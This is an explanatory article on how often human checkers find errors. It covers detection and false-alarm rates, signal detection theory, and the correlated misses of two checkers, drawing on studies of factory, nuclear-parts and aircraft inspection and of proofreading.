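# How often people find errors when they inspect, proofread and double-check

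## What a detection rate measures

Error checking is the examination of finished work for faults. Inspectors do it on production lines, proofreaders on pages, programmers on each other's code, pharmacists on filled prescriptions and, more recently, many kinds of people on drafts written by AI. Since the early 20th century, engineers and psychologists have studied how many of the errors in a piece of work a careful person finds, and it is hardly ever all of them. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) puts the typical error rate at 20 to 30% for most industrial inspection tasks.

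Figures like that are easy to misread, because several different quantities go by the name "error rate".

### Rates and their denominators

In an invented example, an auditor checks 1,000 invoices, 50 of which contain an error. The auditor flags 35 of the faulty invoices and, by mistake, 19 of the 950 sound ones.

- The detection rate (or hit rate) is the share of the errors present that the checker finds: 35 of 50, or 70%.
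- The miss rate is one minus the detection rate: 30%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly marks as faulty: 19 of 950, or 2%.
- Prevalence is the share of checked items that contain an error: 5%.

The same audit gives much lower error rates with a different denominator. The auditor judged 966 of the 1,000 invoices correctly, so the error rate over all items is 3.4%. Of the 946 invoices that passed, 15, or 1.6%, were faulty. Both figures are low mostly because few invoices were faulty. An auditor who passed every invoice unread would have an error rate of only 5% over all items, but a miss rate of 100%.

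People also confuse how often they make errors with how often they catch them. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a review of human error research for people who study spreadsheets, reports that people write formulas with 95 to 98% accuracy, while individual inspectors find only 50 to 60% of seeded errors, which researchers plant so that they know the true number. Accuracy is a percentage of all formulas, whereas detection is a percentage of only the wrong ones. A sheet of 100 formulas written at 97% accuracy contains about three errors, and an inspector in Panko's range would miss one or two of them.

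### How researchers learn the true number of errors

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors there were, including those the checker missed. They get that count by planting errors, checking the work again more thoroughly, or waiting to see what goes wrong.

Seeding, or deliberately planting errors, gives the cleanest count of how many errors people find. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) draws on an experiment in which computer science students verified two simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters planted eight faults in each program, taken from real faults they had come across during fieldwork at signalling contractors. That precaution matters because the realism of planted errors depends on who chooses them. Researchers can only plant errors that somebody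 has already recognised, so the subtlest errors are probably under-represented, which would make the measured detection rate too high. Seeded material also tends to contain far more errors than ordinary work.

Measuring a checker against a more thorough later check uses real errors in real work, but the later checkers miss errors too. Suppose a document contains 100 errors, a routine checker finds 50, and a careful audit finds 30 more. The routine checker appears to have found 50 of 80 errors, or 63%, when the true rate is 50%, because the 20 errors nobody found aren't counted. This bias always overstates the detection rate, and it is largest for the kinds of error that everyone finds hard to spot.

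Later events can show whether a fault was missed, if the fault eventually reveals itself. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) used 30 women whose breast cancer was confirmed by biopsy and 170 who were still free of it after two years. The results of such a design depend partly on the cut-off. A woman whose slow cancer surfaces in the third year is counted as cancer-free, and a cancer that grew after the X-ray may be counted as a miss. The problem is larger in other fields, since many errors in reports and accounts never cause an event that anyone traces back to them.

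People may also check differently when they know someone is watching, which is a concern for any kind of test. Forensic laboratories have argued over this for years, because most of their proficiency tests are "open", meaning that the analyst knows the case is a test. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on a quality programme that slips test cases into ordinary casework, cites research in which analysts behaved differently during tests, and complaints that the tests are too easy. Both would inflate the measured accuracy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* likens a proficiency test to the calibration of an instrument, because failing is strong evidence of a problem but passing does not guarantee accuracy in the field.

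A test can lower the stakes as well as raise attention, and people sometimes do worse on one than in their everyday work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms that they had earlier read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average they did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they also differed less from one another there. Nine readers is a small group, but the result shows that test scores are not always an upper limit on everyday performance.

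### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a colleague of the invented auditor checks the same 1,000 invoices, finds 45 of the 50 errors, and also flags 190 sound invoices. The colleague's detection rate is 90%, compared with the auditor's 70%. The colleague may be better at telling faulty invoices from sound ones, or may just be more willing to call an invoice faulty.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a checker's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones and their readiness to flag items. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that each item gives the checker some strength of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty items tend to give stronger evidence than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, since some sound invoices look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The checker adopts a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags any item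 whose evidence exceeds it. The detection rate is the proportion of faulty items that exceed the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of sound items that do.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% becomes about −1). A d′ of zero means that the checker cannot tell faulty from sound at all. The position of the criterion is

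c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

with zero for a checker who leans neither way, positive values for one who is reluctant to flag, and negative values for one who flags readily.

The auditor's d′ is about 2.6 and the colleague's is about 2.1. The colleague is therefore worse at telling faulty invoices from correct ones, despite finding more errors. The colleague's hit rate is higher because their criterion is lower, about −0.2 compared with about 0.8 for the auditor. The rows below show how much the criterion alone can change the detection rate of a checker whose d′ stays at 2. The top row is Stanislaw and Todorov's example, and the others use the same formulas.

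| Criterion (c) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 2% |

A reader can therefore learn little about skill from a hit rate without a false alarm rate. Quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov the usual cause is a drift in their criterion for calling an item faulty. The remedies that work against this drift would fail if the inspectors were losing the ability to see the faults. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe the alarm among radiologists in 1949 when they learned that different readers classified the same X-ray differently. The readers disagreed partly because they used different criteria.

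d′ measures pure sensitivity only if both spreads are normal and equally wide, and a plain faulty-or-sound task offers no way to test that. When Embrey (1976) applied the theory to people inspecting photographs of nuclear particles, the version that fitted allowed the two spreads to differ in width. A more basic problem outside inspection is that a false alarm rate requires a count of the sound items. A box of ball bearings has a definite number of them, but nobody can say how many there are in a ten-page argument. The detection rates that Panko collects for proofreading, code and spreadsheets come without false alarm rates. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the same theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems. The theory fits most easily where each output is a separate case to accept or reject.

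### Search and decision

Basic signal detection theory describes a checker who has looked at a particular spot and must judge it. Often the checker has to find that spot first. Inspection research therefore splits the task into steps, and Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, list five: set up, present the item, search, decide and respond. Most errors happen during search and decision. In a search error, the checker never finds the faulty spot. In a decision error, the checker finds it but takes it for something harmless. Detection requires both steps to succeed, so a checker who finds 80% of the faulty spots and judges 90% of those correctly has a detection rate of 72%.

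Time affects the two steps differently. The chance of having found the target climbs steeply at first and then flattens, roughly as an exponential curve:

P(detected by time t) ≈ a(1 − e^(−t/s))

where s is the average search time and a is the chance of a correct decision once the target is found. With s at 10 seconds and a at 0.8, the checker detects 51% of faults after 10 seconds, 69% after 20 and 76% after 30. No amount of further looking lifts the figure above 80%. (The full model also subtracts the time that the checker does not spend searching.)

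Ghylin and colleagues tested this on 416 airport screeners, who judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing an improvised bomb. The model accounted for about 80% of the variation in the average screener's data, for both hits and false alarms. Trained screeners took 5.7 seconds on average to report a bomb, and untrained screeners took 9.1. According to the fitted curves, part of the saving came from the search and part from the remaining time. For security reasons, the published detection figures carry an arbitrary multiplier, so they don't show how many bombs the screeners missed. Drury reports in See and colleagues that the combined model correlated above 0.8 with the observed hits and false alarms in all but one case across 11 data sets. These are good fits, but many processes produce a curve that rises and levels off, and the screener study inferred the two steps from response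 times without tracking eye movements.

Search seems to be the weaker of the two steps. See and colleagues describe it as the part of inspection least likely to reach a high level of success, and they note that misses are much more common than false alarms in manufacturing. They also warn that too little time produces misses and too much produces false alarms, presumably because inspectors who search longer find more harmless oddities to misjudge. People checking written work can also fail at either step. A reader may skip the line with the wrong figure, or may read the figure and accept it. Slowing down helps prevent skipped lines, but it doesn't help a reader who has no way of knowing the figure is wrong.

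### Errors that escape one checker, and two

If a piece of work contains N errors and a checker finds a share p of them on average, the expected number that escape is

N(1 − p)

The auditor misses 30% of the 50 faulty invoices, so 50 × 0.3 = 15 get through. The number of missed errors depends as much on how many errors the work contains as on the checker. With 500 faulty invoices, the same auditor would let 150 through.

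It is tempting to extend this to two people by multiplying their miss rates. If each misses 30%, both should miss 9%, and 4.5 of the 50 errors should survive. Littlewood and colleagues show that the multiplication leaves out a term. For two checkers with detection rates p1 and p2,

P(both miss) = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two checkers' chances of a miss rise and fall together from one error to the next. When it is positive, shared misses (errors that both people overlook) are more common than chance would predict.

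Shared misses do not require the two people to talk, to copy, or to slacken because someone else is also checking. It is enough that some errors are harder than others. Let m be the chance that a checker misses a particular error. Two equally able people who work separately will both miss it with probability m². Across all the errors, the average of m² equals the square of the average m plus the variance of m:

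P(both miss) = (average m)² + variance of m

The variance in miss rates is zero if all errors are equally hard to find, and positive otherwise. Suppose that half of the 50 faulty invoices contain easy errors, which any auditor misses 10% of the time, and half contain hard ones, which any auditor misses 50% of the time. The average miss rate is still 30%. But two auditors will both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. That averages 13%, compared with 9% if all the errors were equally hard, so 6.5 errors remain instead of 4.5. The first auditor has already removed most of the easy errors, which leaves the second with a harder set.

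After exclusions, the railway experiment had 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the running program. In one of the two programs, every code reader found one particular fault, while two others were each missed by 78% of them. The average miss rate was 41.2%. If misses were independent, two code readers would both miss 17.0% of the faults, but because some faults are harder to find than others, the figure rises to 23.5%. A reader therefore finds 59% of the faults in a fresh program but only 43% of those that an equally able reader has missed. These two-person figures are calculated from individual results and assume an independent double-check, in which neither person tells the other what to expect. In a primed double-check, where the first person has already said what the answer should be, the share of faults that both miss could well be larger.

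Two people who use different methods can do better, because errors that are hard for one to find may be easy for the other. In the second program, 81% of the code readers missed a fault that only 28% of the testers missed, and 94% of the testers missed one that only 15% of the readers missed. The covariance between readers and testers was negative, so a reader and a tester together would miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with the 21.7% that independence predicts and 25.3% for two readers. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but a reader and a tester would still miss fewer faults (19.9%) than two readers would. The exact values are imprecise because they come from only 16 planted faults and 63 students, but the variance term appears wherever some errors are harder to find than others.

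## Factory and aircraft inspection

Quality managers often cite three figures for how well people inspect. One is that inspectors find 80% of defects, another is that they find 87%, and the third is that they make errors 20 to 30% of the time. These figures roughly agree, but they come from different kinds of evidence. In experiments that report individual results, detection rates range from under 20% to nearly 90%.

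### Where the familiar figures come from

The 87% figure belongs to Joseph Juran, an engineer who was publishing on inspectors' errors by 1935 and whose handbook on quality control became a standard work. According to Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, a post on a manufacturing blog, Juran based the figure on his own studies of inspectors and gave this formula for their accuracy:

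accuracy = (d − k) / (d − k + b)

Here d is the number of defects the inspector reports, k is the number of good units among them, and b is the number of defects the inspector missed but a second "check" inspection found. Juran was therefore measuring a detection rate. False alarms don't lower it, so an inspector who rejected every unit would score 100%. The score is also too high whenever the check inspector misses some of the same defects. An inspector who finds 80 of 100 defects scores 80/92, or 87%, if the check finds only 12 of the remaining 20.

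The 80% figure is harder to trace. In *100% Inspection*, a thread on a forum for quality professionals, RCW asked where Juran had said it, and none of the replies named a publication. One reply attributed the figure to a study of highly technical circuit boards, and said nobody should expect the same rate from people checking whether refrigerators have been painted red.

The range of 20 to 30% is usually credited to *Human Reliability in Quality Control*, a 1975 collection of papers edited by Colin Drury and J. G. Fox. It generalises across many inspection tasks, and people who repeat it seldom say whether the errors are misses, false alarms or both. Most are probably misses, which are more common than false alarms in manufacturing. See and colleagues also cite a 1983 handbook in which Swain and Guttmann put the minimum error rate at 1 in 1,000, a figure that applies mainly to very simple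 accept-or-reject tasks. The two figures differ by a factor of 200 or more, which suggests that error rates depend heavily on the task.

Later sources repeat these figures without their qualifications. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, repeats Juran's 87% and adds that three inspections in a row would raise it to 99.7%. That figure comes from multiplying three miss rates of 13%, which assumes that the defects left after each inspection are no harder to find than the ones already removed.

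*Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973) reports an experiment at IBM in which trained inspectors examined small integrated circuits that worked electrically but had visible anomalies. The inspectors accepted 23% of the faulty chips and rejected 2% of the sound ones. Their detection rate of 77% is close to the folk figure, and their d′ of about 2.8 indicates good discrimination.

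### Inspectors of nuclear weapons parts

A more recent experiment found a similar detection rate but a far higher rate of false rejections. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports that 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry examined 140 parts for eight types of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones.

*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides prepared while the experiment was under way, describes a test of inspectors on small foil tabs from components on which both detonation and safety depend. The plan was to recruit people who had routinely inspected parts for at least a year and train them on the task until they reached 90% accuracy. Each would inspect 100 tabs, then 40 that an earlier inspector had judged with low confidence. For each tab, inspectors decided whether it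 was defective, rated their confidence, listed any defects and thought aloud, which took about a minute on average. Some decisions required fine distinctions, such as whether a fold in the foil was small enough to be acceptable.

With a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 35%, d′ is 1.04 + 0.39, or about 1.4. The criterion is about −0.3, so the inspectors leaned towards rejecting. Both values treat the 82 people as one average inspector. Their sensitivity was about half that of the chip inspectors, and they detected a higher share of defects only because they rejected parts more readily. If they had rejected only 2% of good parts, as the chip inspectors did, the same d′ would have given them a detection rate of about 26%.

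How much those false alarms matter depends on how common defects are. The comparison below applies the two pairs of rates to an imaginary batch of 10,000 parts, in which 1% are defective.

| | Weapons parts inspectors | Chip inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts rejected (of 100) | 85 | 77 |
| Defective parts passed | 15 | 23 |
| Good parts rejected (of 9,900) | 3,465 | 198 |
| Share of rejected parts that are defective | 2.4% | 28% |

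The weapons inspectors would throw out more than a third of the batch, and about 98% of the parts they threw out would be good. A manufacturer may accept that for a part that must not fail, but it would be far too expensive for most products, and 15 defective parts would still get through. Real inspectors might not keep the same criterion if only 1% of parts were defective, because people tend to flag fewer items when faults are rare. They would then throw out fewer good parts but miss more defective ones.

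Accuracy also varied by type of defect, from about 10% for some types to 90% for others in preliminary results, when roughly half of the inspectors had taken part. The exact values may have shifted as more data came in, but with a spread that wide, a plant could have a respectable overall detection rate and still miss one kind of fault almost every time.

See included the 40 doubtful tabs to test whether a second inspector could look only at the parts about which the first was unsure, since inspecting everything twice is expensive. The early results seemed to favour this, but in the final analysis See found it neither effective nor efficient. This is probably because inspectors are unsure about only some of their errors. An inspector who notices a fold and can't decide whether it is too large will report low confidence, but one who never notices a puncture will pass the tab with high confidence,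 and nobody will look at it again.

See had earlier reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s and found large differences between individuals. The review also reported that detection isn't stable over time, so an inspector who catches a fault today may miss it next month, and that no defect is detected by all inspectors. The next experiment shows that this last claim is slightly too strong, though it holds for most of the faults in that experiment.

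### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

Aircraft maintenance inspectors have to find small cracks in a large, cluttered structure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) says that more than 80% of inspections on large transport aircraft are visual. The agency wanted to know how reliable these inspections were under realistic conditions. *Human factors and the reliability of airframe visual inspection* (1997) still described studies of this question as rare.

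Twelve working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days in a hangar inspecting a retired Boeing 737 that had made more than 46,000 flights. They received the same ten job cards (written inspection instructions) and the same toolbox, with a flashlight, mirrors and magnifiers. They were to work at their usual pace. Monitors filmed them and wrote down what they reported, so that nobody lost credit because of poor note-taking.

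One job card used test panels that imitated the fuselage's riveted joints and had 117 cracks of known length. Another covered 98 small brackets, called tie-clips, inside the roof of the aircraft. An eddy-current test had confirmed that 24 of them were cracked. This test induces electric currents in the metal and detects cracks by how they disturb those currents. The report also lists 64 flaws that the aircraft had acquired in service, nearly all of them cracks. The rates below are calculated from the FAA's counts for each inspector.

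| Task | Faults | Average detection rate | Weakest and strongest inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks at rivets on test panels | 117 | 48% | 19% and 66% |
| Cracked tie-clips | 24 | 70% | 50% and 88% |
| Flaws on the aircraft | 64 | 41% | 16% and 53% |

(The panel average leaves out an inspector who mostly marked rivets without saying how many cracks each had.)

All three averages are below 80%, and the 41% is, if anything, too high. Most of the 64 flaws are on the list because at least one of the 12 inspectors found them, so the count leaves out any crack that they all missed. Some flaws were easy to find, and all 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two. But even among the 13 flaws that the FAA considered obvious once located, the average detection rate was only 72%.

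When manufacturers and airlines set inspection schedules, they assume that an inspector can detect cracks of a certain size. The FAA points out that many of the cracks here were smaller than that, so the low detection rates don't mean that the aircraft was dangerous. Some of the misses were also deliberate. Only three inspectors reported a clear crack about five inches above the broken frame, and at least one of the others moved on because the whole frame would need repair anyway.

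False alarms were much less common than in See's experiment. The inspectors wrongly marked about 3% of the sound sites on the panels and 4% of the sound tie-clips. Many of these marks were requests for an eddy-current check, so they would have led to a few minutes' work with an instrument, not a needless repair. Individual inspectors still differed widely. On the panels, one found 69 cracks with 2 false alarms, while another found 73 with 40.

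### Probability-of-detection curves

A single detection rate for the panels depends on which cracks the researchers happened to include, since longer cracks are easier to see. Engineers therefore plot the chance of detection against crack length, and call the result a probability-of-detection curve. For each crack, the data say only whether the inspector found it. The FAA fitted a smooth curve to these yes-or-no results with the probit method, which assumes the form

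PoD(a) = Φ(α + βx)

where a is the length of the crack, x is that length or its logarithm, and Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The fit chooses α and β for each inspector. A large β means a steep curve, so that the inspector goes quickly from missing nearly all cracks to finding nearly all of them as length increases. Engineers often summarise the curve by the length at which it reaches 90%.

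The crack length that an inspector found 90% of the time was between 0.16 and 0.36 inch (4 to 9 mm) for eleven of the inspectors and 0.91 inch (23 mm) for the twelfth. The weakest inspector needed a crack of 0.30 inch for even a 50% chance of finding it, nearly twice the length that the strongest found 90% of the time. All these lengths are measured from the shank of the rivet, whose head hides the first 0.05 inch. In an earlier study of the same panels, a typical eddy-current inspection found cracks of about 0.10 inch 90% of the time.

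The scoring was somewhat generous, because an overlooked crack did not count as a miss if the inspector reported another at the same rivet. When the FAA counted such cracks, the range of lengths for the eleven inspectors became 0.18 to 0.46 inch, mostly because one of them had missed two very long cracks. The length for the twelfth rose to 0.95 inch.

The method did not work on the aircraft itself. Pooled across inspectors, the detection curve for the panels reached 50% at a length of 0.13 inch, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.14. For flaws on the aircraft, the estimate was 4.5 inches, with an interval of 2 to 72 inches, which is too wide to be useful. A half-inch crack on the smooth outer skin is a different target from a half-inch crack inside a door, surrounded by wires and structural parts. Length explained very little of the variation in detection once location, background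 and type of structure varied too. A detection curve describes one task under one set of conditions, so an "80% rule" from circuit boards may not apply to other kinds of checking.

### Search failed more often than decision

The FAA used films of the panel inspection to separate search errors from decision errors. An inspector normally moved along the row of rivets at a steady pace. If the inspector paused at a cracked rivet and moved the flashlight or their head to see it from another angle, the researchers concluded that the search had succeeded and a decision had begun. If the inspector passed a cracked rivet without pausing, the researchers recorded a search failure.

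Usable film existed for 11 of the 12 people. They located between 44% and 69% of the cracked rivets, with an average of 52%, and correctly judged an average of 84% of those they located. Of every 100 cracked rivets, they failed to locate about 48 and misjudged about 8 more, so search failures accounted for roughly 85% of the misses.

The method may exaggerate that share. An inspector who saw a faint line and dismissed it without pausing would count as having failed to see it. The FAA also could not track what happened when an inspector dismissed a mark and then looked again at the same rivet. Even so, the gap between 52% and 84% is large.

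Inspectors differed much more in how they judged the rivets they stopped at. Three reported every cracked rivet they stopped at. The inspector with the 0.91-inch result located 49% of the cracked rivets, which was about average, but dismissed more than half of those as harmless. Searching the panels more slowly would have improved this inspector's results little.

### Why skill did not carry over

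That same inspector was among the best on the real aircraft, finding 34 of the 64 flaws, a total only one other person matched. This inspector also found 19 of the 24 cracked tie-clips, with a single false call. The FAA's explanation is that the cracks in the manufactured panels probably didn't look the way this inspector expected. The inspector who found the most cracks on the panels found the fewest on the aircraft, only 10. The monitors noticed that the poorest performer on the aircraft disliked discomfort and inspected from further away to avoid bending. The panels were easy to reach, so this habit wouldn't have hurt performance there.

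Among the 11 people who did both tasks, the correlation between cracks found on the panels and cracked tie-clips found is about 0.1. With so few people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link can't be ruled out. But the reversals make sense if inspection draws on several separate abilities, in proportions that differ between tasks: looking everywhere, knowing what a fault looks like on a particular surface, knowing where faults tend to occur, and being willing to crawl into a tail cone.

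Knowing where cracks were likely helped inspectors find them. Eleven of the 12 found a pair of matching cracks on the left and right sides of the aircraft, and several had predicted cracks in such places before they looked. But this knowledge could also narrow the search too far. One inspector knew from experience that a crack should be at a certain spot, fetched a magnifying glass to look for it, and missed a plainly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above. Written guidance probably helped less than its designers had hoped. One job card included a drawing of a typical crack, and the aircraft had a crack in exactly that place, partly hidden behind other parts, but only five of the 12 inspectors reported it. Some had read the card once and put it away, and the drawings often showed the structure from an angle that nobody could see on an assembled aircraft.

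Researchers have had limited success in predicting who will inspect well. The FAA found that the three inspectors with the longest aviation careers were among the top performers on the aircraft tasks. Time spent on a particular job card predicted little, but people who worked more slowly across all ten cards found more of the cracked tie-clips (rank correlation 0.77). A study by Thackray, summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation (1996), found no relationship between speed and accuracy in simulated inspections, though people who scored higher on certain tests of mechanical understanding and intelligence were more accurate. Across the field as a whole, See and colleagues conclude that no set of traits yet adequately explains the differences between inspectors.

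Qualified inspectors did little better than other aircraft maintenance workers in an FAA test that used most of the same panels. The 12 inspectors found 50% of the cracks, and the 12 mechanics and people in related jobs found 45%, with similar false alarm rates. Neither brighter surroundings nor an improved flashlight lens made a significant difference.

In a later study of the same type of aircraft, *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, Wenner and Spencer asked 42 inspectors to examine six areas of a Boeing 737. The inspectors again varied widely in the time they took, the number of calls they made and the number of known flaws they found. Such variation makes improvements in inspection hard to prove. The FAA calculated that a second group of 12 inspectors would need a typical 90% length about 27% shorter than the first group's for the difference to be statistically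 significant.

### Training, reference samples and machines

Studies of training suggest that search and decision respond to different remedies, as they should if they fail separately. In *Better Than Hit or Miss*, Peters, Stone and colleagues taught inspectors of metal castings to scan in regular rows. The inspectors then covered more of the surface, but still had trouble telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones. Having something to compare against helps with that decision. The Kansas City Plant's *Evaluation of Subjective Measurement Systems with Focus on Workmanship Scratches and Characterization* found that operators judged the depth of scratches better with a reference standard and an agreed sorting procedure.

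Inspectors can also adjust their criterion. In laboratory experiments by Embrey, people adapted to a change in the defect rate between sessions when they received feedback, and to a change within a session when they had advance warning. Factory inspectors who never learn what they missed get neither the feedback nor the warning.

Other methods make faults easier to see. In penetrant testing, an inspector spreads a liquid over a part, which seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible. See and colleagues call this one of the most sensitive ways to find surface flaws, but they cite studies in which inspectors, who still have to notice and interpret the marks, detected only about 50% of the flaws.

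Machines can do some of the inspecting. In 1983 Drury and Sinclair compared people with an automated system for inspecting jet engine roller bearings, and found neither good enough alone. Ten years later, Hou, Lin and Drury found that combinations of people, sensors and computers usually did better than any one of them. Machine vision has improved so much since then that the old comparisons are a poor guide to current systems, but people and machines still divide the work in a similar way. In 2026 the trade magazine Quality Digest described how software analyses the images, highlights suspicious regions and may recommend a pass, a fail or a review, while inspectors concentrate on the cases that need judgement.

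In the simplest version, inspectors see only what the software flags, so the system's detection rate is the software's rate multiplied by the inspector's. If the software flags 95% of defects and the inspector confirms 85% of those, the system detects about 81%. The inspector never sees the 5% that the software misses, just as the second inspector in See's experiment never saw the parts that the first had passed with confidence.

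Using a machine to search helps most when inspectors are worse at finding possible defects than at judging them. If a machine had pointed the FAA's inspectors to every cracked rivet on the panels, and they had judged the additional ones as well as those they found themselves, their average detection rate would have risen from 43% to 84%. The 84% is probably too high, because the cracks they overlooked were likely fainter. The inspector who dismissed more than half of the cracks would still have detected only 44%.

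## Proofreading text

Text is easier to search than the inside of an aircraft because readers can follow the lines in order, and skilled readers look directly at most of the words. Yet proofreaders miss many errors they look straight at, and they miss some kinds much more often than others. Surface errors, such as misspellings, are visible in the word itself. Meaning errors look well formed, so a reader can recognise them only by understanding the passage or comparing it with something else.

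### Spelling, grammar and meaning

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, compared how well people find spelling errors, meaning errors, and grammar errors, which fall somewhere in between. The participants were 24 adults aged 18 to 24 and 24 aged 64 to 79. Each proofread four passages of about 350 words on paper, two narratives and two harder texts about psychology. Shafto put 24 errors in each passage, eight of each kind. A typical spelling error was "graeter" for "greater". One grammar error, in a sentence about snow on a mountain, was "plaster itself" instead of "plastered itself" or "plasters itself". For the meaning errors, Shafto either used a wrong word, so that snow was "never building up" on a slope where it was in fact building up, or swapped two words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers".

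The participants had seven minutes for each passage, while an earlier study with similar material had allowed young adults a minute and a half. Even with the extra time, participants found and corrected only 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. The older group did as well as the younger group on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning, and scored 53% overall compared with the younger group's 66%.

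Those scores would also fall if people noticed an error but couldn't correct it. To separate the two problems, Shafto printed the errors in bold italics in half of the passages. Readers gave a wrong correction for only 7% of these marked errors, whereas they missed 39% of the unmarked ones, so detection was the main obstacle. Even so, they corrected only 83% of the marked errors, presumably because they left some of them alone. Marking helped most with the meaning errors, raising the score by 37 points to 76%, but readers still failed to correct about a quarter of these when they knew exactly where to look.

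These rates are probably higher than the same people would achieve on ordinary text, because the passages had an error about every 15 words, and readers who have just found several errors have good reason to look for more.

Errors of meaning are much harder to catch than non-words, and Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) offer an explanation in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*. A reader can reject "trcak" just by noticing that it isn't a word. To reject "trial" where the writer meant "trail", the reader has to identify the word, retrieve its meaning and judge whether it fits the sentence. In the researchers' eye-tracking experiments, people became more sensitive to how well a word fitted its context when they were looking for wrong words, but not when they were looking for non-words. A person looking for typos may therefore be reading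 in a way that is poorly suited to catching other errors.

Faults that look normal are hard to find in other kinds of checking too. People who check spreadsheets have trouble finding faulty logic and omissions, and physicians have overlooked an odd sentence in a report.

### How readers repair errors without noticing

Some errors are hard to see even though nothing about them is subtle. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, review experiments in which people read single sentences on a screen while a camera tracked their eyes. After some of the sentences, the experimenters asked whether anything had been wrong. The results came from two experiments with very similar designs:

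| Error | Example | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% |
| Omitted "the" | jumped off swing | 67% |
| Two words swapped | the boy on sat the school bus | about 86% |
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | about 90% |

Some of the misses happen because the eyes skip short words, but even when readers looked directly at both copies of "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. Daydreaming doesn't explain much either, since readers did not speed up on the sentences where they missed an error. Slower readers were slightly better at noticing some of the errors. Children of seven and eight read slowly and often looked at both copies, yet they reported a problem in sentences with the repeated word about as rarely as in correct ones.

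Huang and Staub favour a different explanation, in which readers work out what the writer probably meant. Writers make slips and eyes make mistakes, so a sensible reader treats the words on the page as evidence about the intended sentence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intended sentence given the one that the reader perceives is

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

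Readers infer the intended sentence from how likely anyone is to mean it and how likely a slip is to have turned it into the one on the page. When both are likely, they take the intended sentence and ignore the discrepancy. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" tend to understand it as if it contained "to", because that version is much more plausible and small words often go missing. They are less willing to ignore the extra "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", since writers seldom add a word by accident. Similarly, readers can easily dismiss a repeated "the" as one word seen twice, but "swing swing" is hard to mistake for anything but an error.

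The eye-tracking data partly support this account but also pose a problem for it. When readers noticed a repeated "the", they lingered on it, but when they missed it, their eyes moved just as they did through a correct sentence, without pausing longer or looking back more often. If readers perceive an error and then correct it, their eye movements ought to show some trace of that. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two or more words in mind before fitting them into the sentence, which would let them correct the error before it affects their eye movements. This is still a hypothesis, and they note that brain recordings might reveal a reaction that eye movements don't.

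Whatever the mechanism, the reader feels no doubt, so rechecking only the passages that seemed uncertain would miss these errors. The same problem arose when See tried to send only the doubtful weapons parts to a second inspector.

### Predictable words and familiar texts

If readers rely on expectation, they should miss more errors in predictable words. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* (Harris and Perfetti, 2016) tested this with a 14-page biography of Al Gore that contained 40 misspellings, 10 repeated words and 10 omitted words. Each misspelling replaced one vowel with another without changing the sound. Some students read that Gore had loved the "solar systim" and others read "cosmos systim". The error was caught by 87% of the students who read "solar" and 91% of those who read "cosmos", which rarely comes before "system".

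Overall, students found about 80% of the misspellings in predictable words and 86% of those in unpredictable words, so they missed about 20% and 14%. When the wrong vowel in a predictable word was in an unstressed syllable, they found only 77%.

Harris and Perfetti ran the experiment three times with different students and different instructions.

| What students were told to do | Misspellings found | Repeated words found | Omitted words found |
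|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and follow the content | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| Find errors only | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| Follow the content, and circle any errors they notice | 71% | 31% | 34% |

In Harris and Perfetti's study, telling people to ignore the content and concentrate on errors barely changed how many misspellings they found. Reading mainly for content lowered detection rates by at least 12 percentage points for every kind of error. The true drop may be larger, because Harris and Perfetti excluded 14 people in the content-reading group who circled nothing. They also excluded a few misspellings that hardly anyone found, so the detection rates for misspellings are slightly too high throughout.

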